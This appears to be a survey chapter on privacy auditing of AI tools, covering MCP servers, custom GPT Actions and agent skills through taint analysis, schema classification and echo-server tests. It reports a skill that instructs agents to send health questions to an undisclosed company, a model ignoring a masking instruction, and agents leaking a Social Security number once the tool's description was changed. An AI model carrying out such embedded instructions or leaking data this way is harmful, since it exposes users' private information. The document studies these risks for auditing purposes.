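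Whether the developer has collected the data depends on where this code runs. If Dana installed the server on her own computer, the developer would receive only what the code sent them. If the developer hosted the server, as with a ChatGPT app, they would have both values before the function's first instruction ran. Taint analysis can't detect that collection because it has already happened, but it can show whether the developer then stores the data or passes it on.

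*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that ordinary static analysers often fail to recognise which functions an assistant can call, because developers register tools in many different ways. The variety of programming languages is another problem. In a test of deliberately vulnerable servers reported in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyser detected both of the servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript.

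### MCPPrivacyDetector

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPPrivacyDetector, a three-stage taint analysis tool for MCP servers written in any of five languages.

1. **Convert the code.** An existing tool, CodeQL, turns each server's source code into a database. The same kinds of query then work on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go.

2. **Find candidates and filter them.** Six rules look for signs of sensitive data and places where it might leak, such as a variable named "api_key" or a command that prints an email address. A filter then removes lookalikes. The variable "tokens_used", for example, usually counts units of text and has nothing to do with a secret access token.

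3. **Search for a path.** The program checks whether a sensitive value can reach a sink through assignments, function calls or the fields of an object. It reports a leak only if it can construct the whole path.

Yan and colleagues ran it on 10,655 servers. They found privacy-related information in 6,657 and leakage risks in 1,317, or 12.4% of all servers. They examined 200 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192. They also report no missed leaks, but because they sampled only flagged servers, this check could not find leaks the tool missed in the others.

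The breakdown by rule gives a better idea of what the 12.4% consists of. A server can appear in more than one row.

| What the rule detects | Servers | Who might see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Password, key or other secret printed or logged | 1,110 | Anyone with access to the machine or its logs |
| Personal data such as an email address printed or logged | 628 | Anyone with access to the machine or its logs |
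| Secret written into the code | 293 | Anyone who can read the code |
| Sensitive data sent out or returned to the model | 43 | An outside service or the AI company |
| Sensitive file read | 18 | Nobody else yet |
| Contents of a sensitive file sent out or returned to the model | 10 | An outside service or the AI company |

Most of these findings are careless handling of data, much like what FlowDroid found in popular apps a decade earlier. At most 53 servers, or 0.5% of the total, had a flow to an outside service or back to the model, and some of those flows may be harmless. In one case that Yan and colleagues count as a leak, a server sends an API key, a password for software, in the header of a web request. The key's name suggests that the search company Brave issued it, and the header appears to be the normal way to present a key to its issuer.

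Values returned to the model deserve attention because they enter the context window and can reach the company that runs the assistant without any network call in the server's code. A conventional list of sinks would miss them. But the recipient is then the AI company, so showing a mismatch with the MCP developer's privacy policy would require evidence about the developer.

Logs are more ambiguous. On Dana's own computer, a log containing her email address stays with her unless something else collects it. On a hosted server, the same logging code would be evidence that the developer keeps the address, which outsiders normally can't observe. Yan and colleagues' count doesn't separate the two situations, so the 12.4% is a rate of risky coding, not the share of MCP developers who secretly collect data.

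### Comparing descriptions with code

MCPPrivacyDetector has no disclosure to check the flows against. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses each tool's description, including its schema, as the disclosure and compares it with the tool's code. It counts a tool as inconsistent if the code doesn't do what is described or has effects that the description leaves out. In the paper's example, a weather tool also saves the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

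They gave each tool's description and code to an LLM and prompted it twice, once to check that the two matched and once to look for a mismatch. LLMs tend to agree with whatever a question implies, so another prompt settled any conflict between the answers. Of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, 9.93% had descriptions inconsistent with their code. Most of these descriptions promised functions that the code did not provide, which is a nuisance for users but rarely a privacy violation.

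A skill's main file may both tell the user what the skill is for and instruct the agent to send a question to a particular web address. That instruction can cause a data flow just as a line of Python can, but conventional taint analysis can't trace it because it is written in ordinary language. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills for leaked passwords and keys and found problems in 520. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), detecting 76.3% of the cases required reading the text and the code together.

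### SkillPrivus

*SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis from leaked passwords to personal data in general. Without running a skill, the tool compares what the skill claims to do with what its code and written instructions would make an agent do.

It first discards skills that show no sign of handling personal data. It then extracts "data moves" from the rest. A data move is one operation (read, infer, save, send or delete) on one type of information. In code, it traces back from the operation to the statements that determine the values involved, and in instructions, it keeps the relevant passage. It records the file name and line numbers for every move so that a person can check it.

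An LLM then judges whether each move is appropriate. The test borrows from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. If *P* is the set of moves that the skill's stated purpose justifies and *D* is the set that people would normally accept for that kind of data, such as health or financial records, a move *m* passes only if

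*m* ∈ *P* ∩ *D*.

The second condition matters because developers write their own statements of purpose, and a vague enough statement could justify anything. For the same reason, the tool requires health data, passwords and information other people shared in confidence to stay on the user's machine unless the skill asks for consent.

One skill offers to let users "talk to your Apple Health data". Reading the records on the user's computer passes the test, but the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the user's health questions to api.transition.fun, an outside company that the description doesn't mention. SkillPrivus flagged 11 of the skill's 25 moves.

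Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues collected 726 skills from public marketplaces and repositories. They excluded 118 that did not handle personal data and 45 that could not be analysed, which left 563. SkillPrivus flagged at least one move in 307 of these skills (54.5%). It flagged 2,144 of the 22,158 individual moves (9.7%).

About a third of the flagged moves involved an unsuitable recipient. More than half involved a type of information that went beyond the stated purpose, and 2.4% involved excessive permissions. Many flags therefore don't concern collection by the developer. For example, a skill for searching the user's Chrome history copied the whole history to a temporary folder that other programs on the computer could read, and never deleted the copy. This is a risk even though no data left the computer.

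Other flags look too strict. SkillPrivus flagged a skill for managing Zoom meetings because it sent login credentials to Zoom's own servers, but the skill probably has to do this to create a meeting. SkillPrivus also checks data flows against the skill's short description rather than a privacy policy, so a developer may have disclosed some of the flagged flows elsewhere.

### How well people agree about appropriateness

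To check the judgments, three doctoral students independently labelled 311 moves from 21 skills. SkillPrivus's labels matched theirs 83.2% of the time on average, about as often as the students' labels matched one another's (83.4%). Agreement was much weaker by Cohen's kappa, at 0.346 for SkillPrivus and 0.478 between the students.

Kappa is calculated as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Putting in 0.832 and 0.346 gives a *p*ₑ of about 0.74. Chance agreement is this high because most moves are plainly acceptable. If the students had approved 85% of the moves, a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 85% of the time without detecting a single violation, and its kappa would have been zero.

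SkillPrivus did better than that, but it got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the students got about halfway. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues call the agreement substantial for a question on which people differ. The 83.2% alone doesn't justify that description, and judging by the kappa, the tool is noticeably less reliable than another human reader.

The test was also fairly easy. The team chose skills with clear descriptions that required little specialist knowledge, and the students judged the flows as SkillPrivus had reconstructed them, so they could not label any flow the tool had missed.

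Replacing the LLM changed the results considerably. On 37 skills from the chip company NVIDIA, gpt-oss-120b, the open model used in the main study, flagged 7.26% of the data moves it extracted, while OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 2.66% of its own. The two models largely agreed on which skills contained the most data moves (a rank correlation of 0.91) but agreed much less on which contained the most violations (0.45). The 54.5% figure therefore partly reflects how readily gpt-oss-120b flags violations.

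SkillPrivus assesses whether a data flow is appropriate, not just whether the developer disclosed it, so its results depend on judgment. It could flag a job-search tool that openly required a copy of every message, but another model or person might not.

### Access to the code

These methods work only if the auditor can read the code or instructions. Android and WeChat deliver apps to the user's phone, skills arrive as files, and many developers of MCP servers publish their source code. Even published code may not show how a server behaves in use. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that source code can't reveal the settings of a particular deployment or whether that deployment enforces its access controls.

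Reading a skill also doesn't show an auditor what happens to data after it reaches the first outside server. The instructions in the Apple Health skill identify the company that receives the user's questions, but what the company does with them depends on its private code. An auditor can't read any of the developer's code for a custom GPT's Action and has to work from the schema.

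## Reading tool schemas when the code is hidden

A schema can stand in for the code because the model relies on the schema alone to decide what data to send. If the developer wants phone numbers, the schema needs a field for them, with a name or description clear enough for the model to fill it correctly. An Android app works just as well if the developer calls a variable "x7", but a model would probably put the wrong value, or none, in a schema field with that name and no description.

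Developers have room to write specific descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a parameter's description can be up to 700 characters long and an endpoint's up to 300.

### What a schema reveals

Here is the job-search GPT's schema again, still simplified, with the descriptions removed and some other details added:

```
servers:
  - url: https://api.jobs.example      # first recipient
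paths:
  /search:
    get:
      operationId: searchJobs
      x-openai-isConsequential: false  # allows "Always allow"
      parameters:
        - name: email                  # specific data
          required: true
        - name: phone
          required: false              # may stay empty
        - name: salary
          required: false
        - name: original_text          # could hold anything
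          required: true
```

An auditor can see from the schema which server receives the data and which fields the model may or must fill. The "isConsequential" line affects how often Dana has to approve a request. OpenAI requires her approval for every call if the value is "true", but lets her choose "Always allow" if it is "false". When a developer leaves the line out, ChatGPT treats GET requests, which normally fetch information, as "false" and all others as "true". But a GET request can carry personal data in its parameters, so Dana could choose "Always allow" on her first job search and then send later messages to the job board without another prompt.

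The schema doesn't show how long the job board keeps her email address or whether it passes the address to recruiters. The server can also record information that the schema leaves out, such as when each call arrives and, if users have to sign in, which account it belongs to. Developers configure sign-in separately from the schema.

Under OpenAI's newer rules, plugins in 2026 are supposed to get a user's location through a separate channel, so an auditor who read only a plugin's input schema might find no location field even if the plugin received it.

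### How the two large audits collected schemas

Wu's and Carrillo's teams both worked from schemas, but they collected and counted them differently.

| | Wu and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crawl | May 2024 | April 2024, plus an existing dataset |
| GPTs found | 119,274 | 343,122 |
| GPTs with an Action | About 5,500 | 8,192 |
| Material analysed | 4,592 Actions | 44,102 parameters from 5,286 GPTs |
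| Classification scheme | 145 data types in 24 categories | 83 categories, nearly all of personal data |
| Classifier | GPT-4o, given similar examples | RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task |

Wu and colleagues took links from 12 outside indexes, the largest being a GitHub list with more than 85,000 working entries. They copied only 151 GPTs from OpenAI's store. Carrillo and colleagues collected 96,521 links from the website GPTStore.ai, retrieved details of 85,478 GPTs from OpenAI, and combined them with BeeTrove, a dataset of 334,348 GPTs.

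Neither sample is random. Both consist of public GPTs that someone had listed, so they miss GPTs that people kept private or shared only with colleagues. In Wu's sample, 4.6% of the GPTs had an Action, compared with 2.4% in Carrillo's.

Carrillo's team then excluded 2,906 GPTs with Actions, more than a third of the total, because their program could not extract the parameters consistently. Those GPTs may have requested more or less personal data than the rest.

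The results also depend on what each study counted. Wu's team analysed each distinct Action once and then calculated how many GPTs contained it. Carrillo's team counted an Action's parameters once for every GPT that used it, so popular Actions have more weight in their data. They report 8,075 instances for webpilot.ai, a web-browsing service. That is more than the number of GPTs they analysed, so the figure presumably refers to parameters. If so, one service accounts for nearly a fifth of their data.

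### Wu's classifier

The schemas in Wu's crawl contained 40,261 descriptions of data, and developers used many phrases for the same thing. One developer wrote "city, state (Required)", while another asked in French for the name of a municipality. Wu and colleagues sorted the descriptions as follows.

1. **Start from an existing list.** They began with the data types in Google's Data Safety form for Android apps. Three people then compared the list with 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions and added types where nothing fitted, such as security credentials. This gave them 79 types.

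2. **Find similar examples.** For each new description, a program searched the 1,000 labelled ones for the five closest in meaning. It did this by converting each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measuring the distances between them.

3. **Ask the LLM.** GPT-4o received the description and the five examples. It chose a broad category first and then a specific type within it. For "Phone number for recruiters to call", it should choose "personal information" and then "phone number".

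4. **Extend the list.** GPT-4o put 35% of the descriptions under "other". The team had another OpenAI model, o1, propose new types for these, and human reviewers kept 66. The final list of 145 types covered 92% of the descriptions.

Wu's team found that Actions collect 145 types of data, but not all of these are personal, because the team classified everything an Action accepts. The full list includes weather measurements, sports teams and stock ticker symbols.

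Three reviewers checked the classifier on 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions. It chose the right category for 92.8% of them and the right type for 91.5%. About a fifth of the errors came from empty descriptions, where the classifier had only a field name such as "dbconfig". Another quarter came from descriptions that fitted several categories. For example, one field was meant to contain the user's name or, if that was unavailable, the GPT's name.

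The classifier made some mistakes because of a single misleading word. For example, it labelled a setting for "whether to use short URLs" as a URL, although its value could only be true or false.

An error rate of 8.5% would mean about 3,400 wrong labels among the 40,261 descriptions. These errors would hardly affect the result for a common data type such as search queries. But Wu's team found health data in only 0.3% of GPTs with Actions, so a few wrong labels could change that result considerably. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether this happened.

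### Carrillo's classifier

Carrillo and colleagues based their data categories on privacy law and left out data that doesn't concern a person. They took an existing list of personal data types, based mainly on US rules, and added the GDPR's special categories, such as religion and genetic data. They also added a "conversation" category for fields like "original_text" that can contain a user's whole message.

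Three members of the team independently labelled 300 parameters from different GPTs. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.59 on the first 100 parameters. They disagreed, for example, about whether a field called "user_input" counted as conversation. After they discussed such cases and rewrote their instructions, alpha rose to 0.84 on the other 200.

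Random sampling produced few examples of rare types, so the team searched for more. They grouped similar parameters and labelled some from each group, and they used GPT-4o to suggest parameters that an early version of their classifier had missed. This brought the total to 775 labelled parameters. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, by training it further on these examples. For each parameter, the model received the parameter's name and description and those of the GPT.

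They then compared it with GPT-4o.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 85% |
| F1 for email addresses | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| F1 for medical history | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| F1 for non-personal data | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories equally, so a category with one example counts as much as a category with 300. This put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because its test included several tiny categories that RoBERTa's test left out. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and RoBERTa still scores clearly higher on it.

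No one has run Carrillo and colleagues' classifier and Wu's on the same parameters, so the result doesn't directly test which method is better, though Carrillo and colleagues treat it as evidence for theirs. Wu's team searched for the five most relevant examples for every description, and their version of GPT-4o achieved over 91% accuracy on a different classification scheme.

RoBERTa performed worst on an important category, which appears to be "conversation" under an earlier name, "unknown". The published test has a row for "unknown" but none for "conversation", and its other 32 labels match those in the final results. The model found 62% of the fields in this category, and 71% of the fields it assigned to the category were correct.

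The final results also cover only 32 types of personal data, although the scheme has 83 categories. None of the 32 is for income or bank accounts, but when the researchers read individual schemas, they found payment GPTs that requested bank account numbers. The "salary" field in the job-search GPT would also have had no suitable category.

### What the schemas asked for

Carrillo and colleagues classified 15,392 of the 44,102 parameters, or 34.9%, as personal or sensitive.

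| Type of data | Parameters | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 5,083 | 11.5% |
| Web addresses | 2,568 | 5.8% |
| Language | 2,493 | 5.7% |
| Passwords and similar secrets | 779 | 1.8% |
| Email addresses | 654 | 1.5% |
| CVs | 134 | 0.3% |
| Medical history | 98 | 0.2% |
| Phone numbers | 93 | 0.2% |
| All other personal types | 3,490 | 7.9% |

The first three rows make up about two-thirds of the personal total. A web address can lead to someone's online CV, and a language can hint at where a person comes from, but most users would not mind giving a translation service the name of a language. Without these three types, the share falls to 11.9%.

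Classification errors probably inflate the 34.9% as well. RoBERTa's published precision and recall imply that it recognised about 91% of personal fields as personal, but also labelled 16% of non-personal fields as personal. If *p* is the true share of personal fields and the same error rates held for all 44,102 parameters, then

0.35 = 0.91*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 0.25. This is a rough correction. The test set contained many borderline fields that the team had selected to find rare types, and the model probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. The true share is therefore likely to be somewhere between 25% and 35%.

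Wu and colleagues report that 46.5% of GPTs with Actions had an Action that requested a search query, a type that includes the user's raw input. The figures were 6.5% for an email address, 3.8% for a name and 0.4% for a phone number. About half of the Actions requested at least five types of data and a fifth requested at least ten, although these counts include non-personal types such as dates and product details.

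A few GPTs requested much more than the invented job-search GPT does. Carrillo and colleagues found a real GPT for hiring or job searches that requested ten types of personal information, including the user's full name, phone number, location and salary. A medical assistant GPT requested eleven, including a patient number, birth date and home address.

A field that few GPTs request can still appear in heavily used ones. Users had held about 973,000 conversations with GPTs that requested CVs, compared with about 347,000 with those that requested email addresses and 8,000 with those that requested medical histories. These totals include every conversation with the GPTs, even if the user never provided the requested data or the model never called the Action.

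### API keys and passwords

In Wu's crawl, 9.1% of GPTs with Actions, or about 500 GPTs, requested a security credential. Most of these, 6.1% of GPTs with Actions, requested API keys. Another 2.2% requested access tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, and 0.7%, or about 40 GPTs, requested passwords.

Carrillo's results are similar. Their instructions to GPT-4o treated API keys like passwords, and 473 GPTs, about 9% of those analysed, had a field in the password category. The two samples probably overlap a good deal, so the similarity is little evidence about GPTs elsewhere, but it suggests that the classifiers recognised credentials in much the same way.

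An API key can be part of ordinary authentication, since many web services use keys to identify and bill the software that calls them. In the Action's authentication settings, which are separate from the schema, the GPT's builder can choose no authentication, an API key or OAuth, a standard that lets users sign in to a service without giving the GPT their password. If the builder chooses an API key, OpenAI encrypts it for storage and adds it to each request, so the key doesn't have to appear in the schema and the model doesn't have to fill it in.

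A builder may put the key in the schema anyway. Some services expect it in the web address, and a builder who can't get the authentication settings to work may write it into a parameter's description. This is careless because anyone who can download the manifest can read the key. But the key belongs to the builder, so the user hasn't disclosed anything.

The settings provide for a single key supplied by the builder, which doesn't work if each user needs their own, for example because the service bills users individually. In *How to handle user API keys in custom actions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant suggested using OAuth or passing users' keys through another server. Adding an "api_key" field to the schema is less work, but users then have to paste a secret key into the chat.

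OpenAI's 2024 rules for Actions and 2026 rules for plugins ban collecting passwords and API keys, even if the developer uses the key only to log in. When a schema's "api_key" field has no description, a reader can't tell whose key the model is supposed to send, so some of the 500 GPTs may have exposed only their builders' secrets.

Requests for users' passwords are harder to excuse. Cax TaskPal, a GPT for managing tasks, asked users for their username and password. The reason given to Wu's team was that they were needed for OAuth, which normally lets users connect an account without giving their password to a third-party app.

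### Schemas on MCP servers

An MCP server also has to describe its tools before an assistant can use them, so auditors can apply the same approach to this newer format. For *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) contacted 332,130 remote MCP server addresses in November 2026. Of these, 101,363 returned their tool lists without requiring a login, and the lists contained about 1.18 million entries. Another 159,724 addresses required credentials. The researchers were looking for advertising, but their collection shows how many schemas outsiders can read without access to a server's code.

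Newer schemas may also be easier to process. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and got 195 of them to work. None of their 2,766 tools had a fatal schema error, but 58.8% lacked optional safety annotations, so an auditor could not rely on the annotations to find out what a tool does.

The largest collection comes from source code. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2026) describes 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, collected to study what the tools do. An auditor could use any of these collections to produce newer figures on the personal data that tools request, but many of the tools run on users' own computers, where filling in a field doesn't send anything to the developer.

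### Fields that stay empty and fields that carry too much

Both GPT audits count requested fields as collected data, which can overstate collection. The phone field stayed empty in Dana's call, and the model may never fill an optional field if the GPT has few users or few of them mention the information.

GPTs may never call some of their Actions. Wu and colleagues found an Action called "OpenAI Profile" in 1.93% of GPTs with Actions. It connected to OpenAI's own models, which a GPT can already use, and included a function for retrieving the user's phone number and email address. OpenAI had once supplied it as an example in the tool for building GPTs, and Wu's team suspects many builders left it in by accident. They found two other examples, for weather data and a fictional pet shop, in 0.47% and 0.20% of GPTs. An audit of schemas counts the fields in these leftovers the same as fields a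 developer chose.

A schema can also make collection look more limited than it is. The GPT for checking pneumonia symptoms sent users' X-rays to its server as long strings of characters. A schema can list such a field as text, the same type it would use for a city or a job title. Free-text fields leave the model to decide how much of a message to include. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three older models and found that 81–88% of tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need.

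In one schema from Carrillo's collection, the developer asked for the user's full request in an "original_text" field, to help improve the service, but instructed the model to replace sensitive details such as names with asterisks. The field's name suggests broad collection, but the instruction suggests that the developer wanted to avoid receiving personal details. To find out whether the server receives them anyway, an auditor has to send a message containing a name and look at the resulting call.

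## Dynamic analysis when the traffic runs between servers

The basic technique of dynamic analysis is to send a made-up name and look for it in the outgoing data. On a phone, the auditor can record the data as it leaves the device. With a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT, the auditor has to look for the name somewhere else, because the user's device never contacts the plugin or custom GPT's developer.

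### The procedure on a phone

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) applied taint analysis to a whole phone while its apps ran. A later version of the paper reports that the analysis slowed a processor-heavy test by 32%. It also reports that 20 of 30 popular apps potentially misused private information in 2010, and that a repeat in 2012 found a similar share.

Many later studies examine network traffic instead. Moran and colleagues compared Spanish apps with their policies and labels and found many conflicts.

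1. **Prepare the phone.** They used three Xiaomi Redmi 10 phones, modified to give them full control of the operating system. They listed the personal data on each phone, such as its advertising ID, location and email address. Before each test they restored the phone to a clean state, installed one app and granted every permission it declared, so that no dialog would interrupt the run.

2. **Drive the app.** They left the app idle for 120 seconds to catch background traffic. For the next 180 seconds, a program called Monkey produced random taps and other input, one event every 150 milliseconds. That allows about 1,200 events per app.

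3. **Decrypt the traffic.** They routed the app's traffic through mitmproxy, a program that poses as the destination server, decrypts and records each request, and then forwards it. Some apps accept only one particular security certificate and would reject the proxy. To get around this, the team used Frida, a tool that changes a program's behaviour while it runs, to disable the check.

4. **Search for the known values.** They reversed common forms of compression and encoding, then searched web addresses, headers, cookies and message bodies for each value on the list. They also searched for hashes, which are fixed codes calculated from a value. The same email address always produces the same hash, so a company can recognise a person by it.

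5. **Identify the recipient.** The traffic contains a domain name, which the auditor has to match to a company. Ziepel and colleagues list several ways to do this, including registration records and published lists of domain owners. In Moran's data, eight of the 20 most frequent recipient domains belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The team recorded 56,810 requests and found personal data in 84% of them. Almost all of these contained the phone's model, while only 172 contained its precise location. The team also searched for email addresses, but these do not appear in its published list of findings, where the rarest item appeared in four requests.

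Finding a planted value in the traffic is strong evidence of a data flow, but not finding it is only weak evidence that there is none. Random taps reach only a small part of most apps' code and are unlikely to complete a sign-up form, so they may not trigger the flow. Moran and colleagues add that some data flows occur only after a consent prompt or longer use. A person can explore an app more thoroughly but needs much more time.

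### What a proxy on the user's device misses

If Dana ran a proxy on her laptop while using the job-search GPT, the proxy would record her message to ChatGPT and the answer, but no request to the job board. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists plugins, connectors and GPT Actions among the products that contact outside services from networks OpenAI operates.

An auditor can't install a proxy on those networks, and the connection is encrypted. OpenAI requires Actions to use a valid public certificate. It also advises plugin developers to use mutual TLS, in which both servers prove their identity, so that a developer can check that a call comes from ChatGPT.

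This arrangement has one privacy advantage over a phone app. When an app contacts a server directly, the server receives the user's IP address, which can reveal an approximate location. The job board instead receives an address belonging to OpenAI. OpenAI says this address identifies its network but not a particular user or workspace.

The call itself can still carry a lot of information. OpenAI tells developers that ChatGPT may send parts of a conversation to an Action's endpoint, and each request can contain almost 100,000 characters, which is probably enough for Dana's whole conversation.

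### Trackers on chatbot websites

Recording traffic on the user's device does show what a chatbot's own web page sends to other companies. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested this on 20 popular chatbots. They created a new account on each, opened the site in Chrome and entered the prompt "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health question with a location request. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email address, including encoded and hashed versions.

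Seventeen of the chatbots shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen sent the web address or identifier of the conversation, often because advertising and analytics code reports the address of whatever page it is on. The recipient can use the address to link information about the same chat, though the address doesn't contain the conversation's text.

Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service. Clarity records what appears on a page, including chatbot conversations, so that the site's owner can review how people use it. The privacy policies of all three chatbots listed some outside recipients but not Clarity.

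Even this traffic doesn't always reveal the final recipient. Microsoft Copilot sent its Clarity data to an address on Copilot's own domain. ChatGPT's page sent data to chatgpt.com that included fields associated with the analytics companies Datadog and Statsig. An auditor who sorts requests by domain would list the chatbot company as the recipient and would not learn whether its servers passed any of the data on.

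Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, in which Jazlan and colleagues found no third party receiving conversation text or the user's identity. They counted 13 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain in private chats, compared with 178 in normal chats, but the 178 covers all 20 chatbots. They also recorded normal chats from page load but private chats only after private mode was on, so the private count leaves out some trackers that run at loading. Private mode probably reduces tracking, though by less than the drop from 178 to 13.

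The study deliberately excluded plugins. Its method could show whether ChatGPT's page sent information about Dana's chat to an analytics company, but not whether the job board received her phone number.

### Places to observe a tool call

To see the values in a tool call, an auditor has to control one end of the connection or rely on what the chat page shows.

| Where the auditor looks | What the auditor can record | What remains hidden |
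|---|---|---|
| Browser on the user's device | Messages to the assistant, web trackers, sometimes the schema | The call, except for any part that the chat page shows |
| The auditor's own endpoint behind a copied schema | Everything the platform sends to that endpoint | What the real developer's server does |
| An MCP client that the auditor runs | Calls to the real server and its replies | How ChatGPT would have filled in the same call |
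| A monitor attached to a local agent | Calls to all the agent's tools during normal use | Calls made by hosted assistants |

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei and colleagues (2025) automated Chrome to open GPTs and recorded the requests that the page sent to OpenAI. These requests contained the schemas of the GPTs' Actions, so they showed the data that the Actions requested, much as the manifests had for Wu's team. Of 1,568 GPTs with outside services, 738 (47%) collected users' queries or other conversation text. This is close to the 46.5% that Wu and colleagues found for search queries, although the two studies defined their categories differently.

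Wei and colleagues then used an LLM to compare the data each GPT requested with the GPT's purpose. It flagged 18 of 1,293 GPTs for requesting unnecessary data, and the team checked each flagged GPT by talking to it until it called its Actions. They confirmed unnecessary collection in eight. The LLM was wrong about four, another four had services that no longer responded, and one required users to sign up, which leaves one unexplained. The tests took place between July and October 2024.

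One of the eight GPTs made online CVs. It prompted users for their name, email address and "desired password", but the server generated its own password for the finished page. Users might well have entered a password they used elsewhere.

This small check shows why it helps to run the software, since an audit of schemas alone would have counted the four GPTs with dead services as collecting data. But an auditor who talks to a GPT sees only what the platform reports about the call. Carrillo and colleagues point out that users had to approve calls without first seeing the specific data to be sent, and recommend an editable preview.

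### Three echo servers

Carrillo and colleagues therefore took the developer's place. They chose three Actions from their collection, set up a small server for each that only printed the parameters it received, and connected GPTs to these servers. They then typed messages containing known information into each GPT and compared the messages with the parameters the server received.

| Test | Fields in the schema | What the server received |
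|---|---|---|
| Weather-Echo | A single location field | The location exactly as the user had written it |
| Conversation-Echo | "original_text", with an instruction to mask sensitive details such as names | The user's full prompt with nothing masked |
| LeetCV | Contact details, salary, past jobs, job title, CV and others | Every detail from the prompt that fitted a field, with the other fields empty |

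The weather test checked whether ChatGPT would add a location that the user hadn't given. When the prompt named no place, the location field was missing or empty, and Carrillo and colleagues found no coordinates or location derived from the user's IP address. If Dana mentioned Leeds, a weather service would presumably receive it, but the service would not learn where she was if she didn't say.

Conversation-Echo used the "original_text" field, whose developer had asked the model to replace names with asterisks. Despite that instruction, the server received the whole prompt, including the personal information. When the team left the field out of the schema, the server received no conversation text.

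Carrillo and colleagues take such instructions as a sign that developers misunderstand the system, since the platform doesn't remove personal data by default. That seems a little harsh, because the model reads the field's description and writes the value, so it could have followed the instruction. The developer's mistake was to rely on the instruction without checking what the server received.

In the LeetCV test, the model tried to fill every field for which the prompt contained information. This suggests that a longer schema leads to more data collection even if the service works without the extra fields. If Dana mentioned her phone number while complaining about nuisance calls, the model might put it into the job board's "phone" field.

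The three hand-run cases that Carrillo and colleagues report show that ChatGPT could send unmasked text despite an instruction to mask it, but not how often it did so. GPTs ran on GPT-4o when the team described them, and a newer model might follow the masking instruction more reliably. The tests also can't show what real users sent to the original developers.

A copied schema also lacks the GPT builder's instructions, which influence the model and which outsiders usually can't read. A test GPT with the same schema but different instructions might send different values to an echo server.

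Carrillo and colleagues found nothing in the calls they examined that would let a developer link a user's sessions, though they don't rule this out for other Actions or for users who sign in. However, their servers printed parameters, and a platform could also put an identifier in the request headers. Auditors of mobile apps routinely search headers, and an echo server should log them too.

The method needs few resources and gives direct evidence of transmitted data. An auditor starting now would have to adapt it, since personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. The equivalent would be an app with an MCP server that logs each tool call.

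### Running the client

An auditor can also take the assistant's place. In MCP, the client is the program that passes the model's tool calls to servers and returns the results. If the job board ran a public MCP server, the auditor could connect a client to it and log every value it sends and every reply. This tests the developer's real server, which an echo server can't do.

However, the auditor's client would use its own model and instructions, so it might fill in the fields differently than ChatGPT does. Some developers' servers would also refuse the connection. Many require a login, and a developer who uses mutual TLS can reject every client except ChatGPT.

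*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) turns this kind of logging into a continuous check. Its tool, AudAgent, works with MCP and with AutoGen and LangChain, two frameworks for building AI agents. It captures the traffic between an agent, its model and its tools, and uses Microsoft's Presidio to find personal data in the text. It then compares each finding with a privacy policy and can block calls that violate it.

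In one test, a user gave an agent partial information about a friend called Bob and asked it to search for the rest. The user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. The model included Bob's email address in a call to a web search tool, and AudAgent flagged the call.

To interpret a policy, AudAgent asks several LLMs to extract its claims and keeps those with enough votes. Suppose each of *M* models judges a claim correctly with probability *α*, independently of the others, and the claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If *m* models vote for the claim, the probability that it is correct is

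1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a label that three of them vote for has about a 94% probability of being correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation. LLMs trained on similar text may misread the same sentence in the same way, so the real figure is probably lower.

They also tested whether agents would send a US Social Security number to a web search tool. Agents using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all refused. The researchers then described the same tool as one for saving files. The agents using Claude and Gemini sent the number, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and only the agent using GPT-4o refused. The tool's description affected whether the agents sent the number, so an auditor who copies a schema has to copy the descriptions word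 for word.

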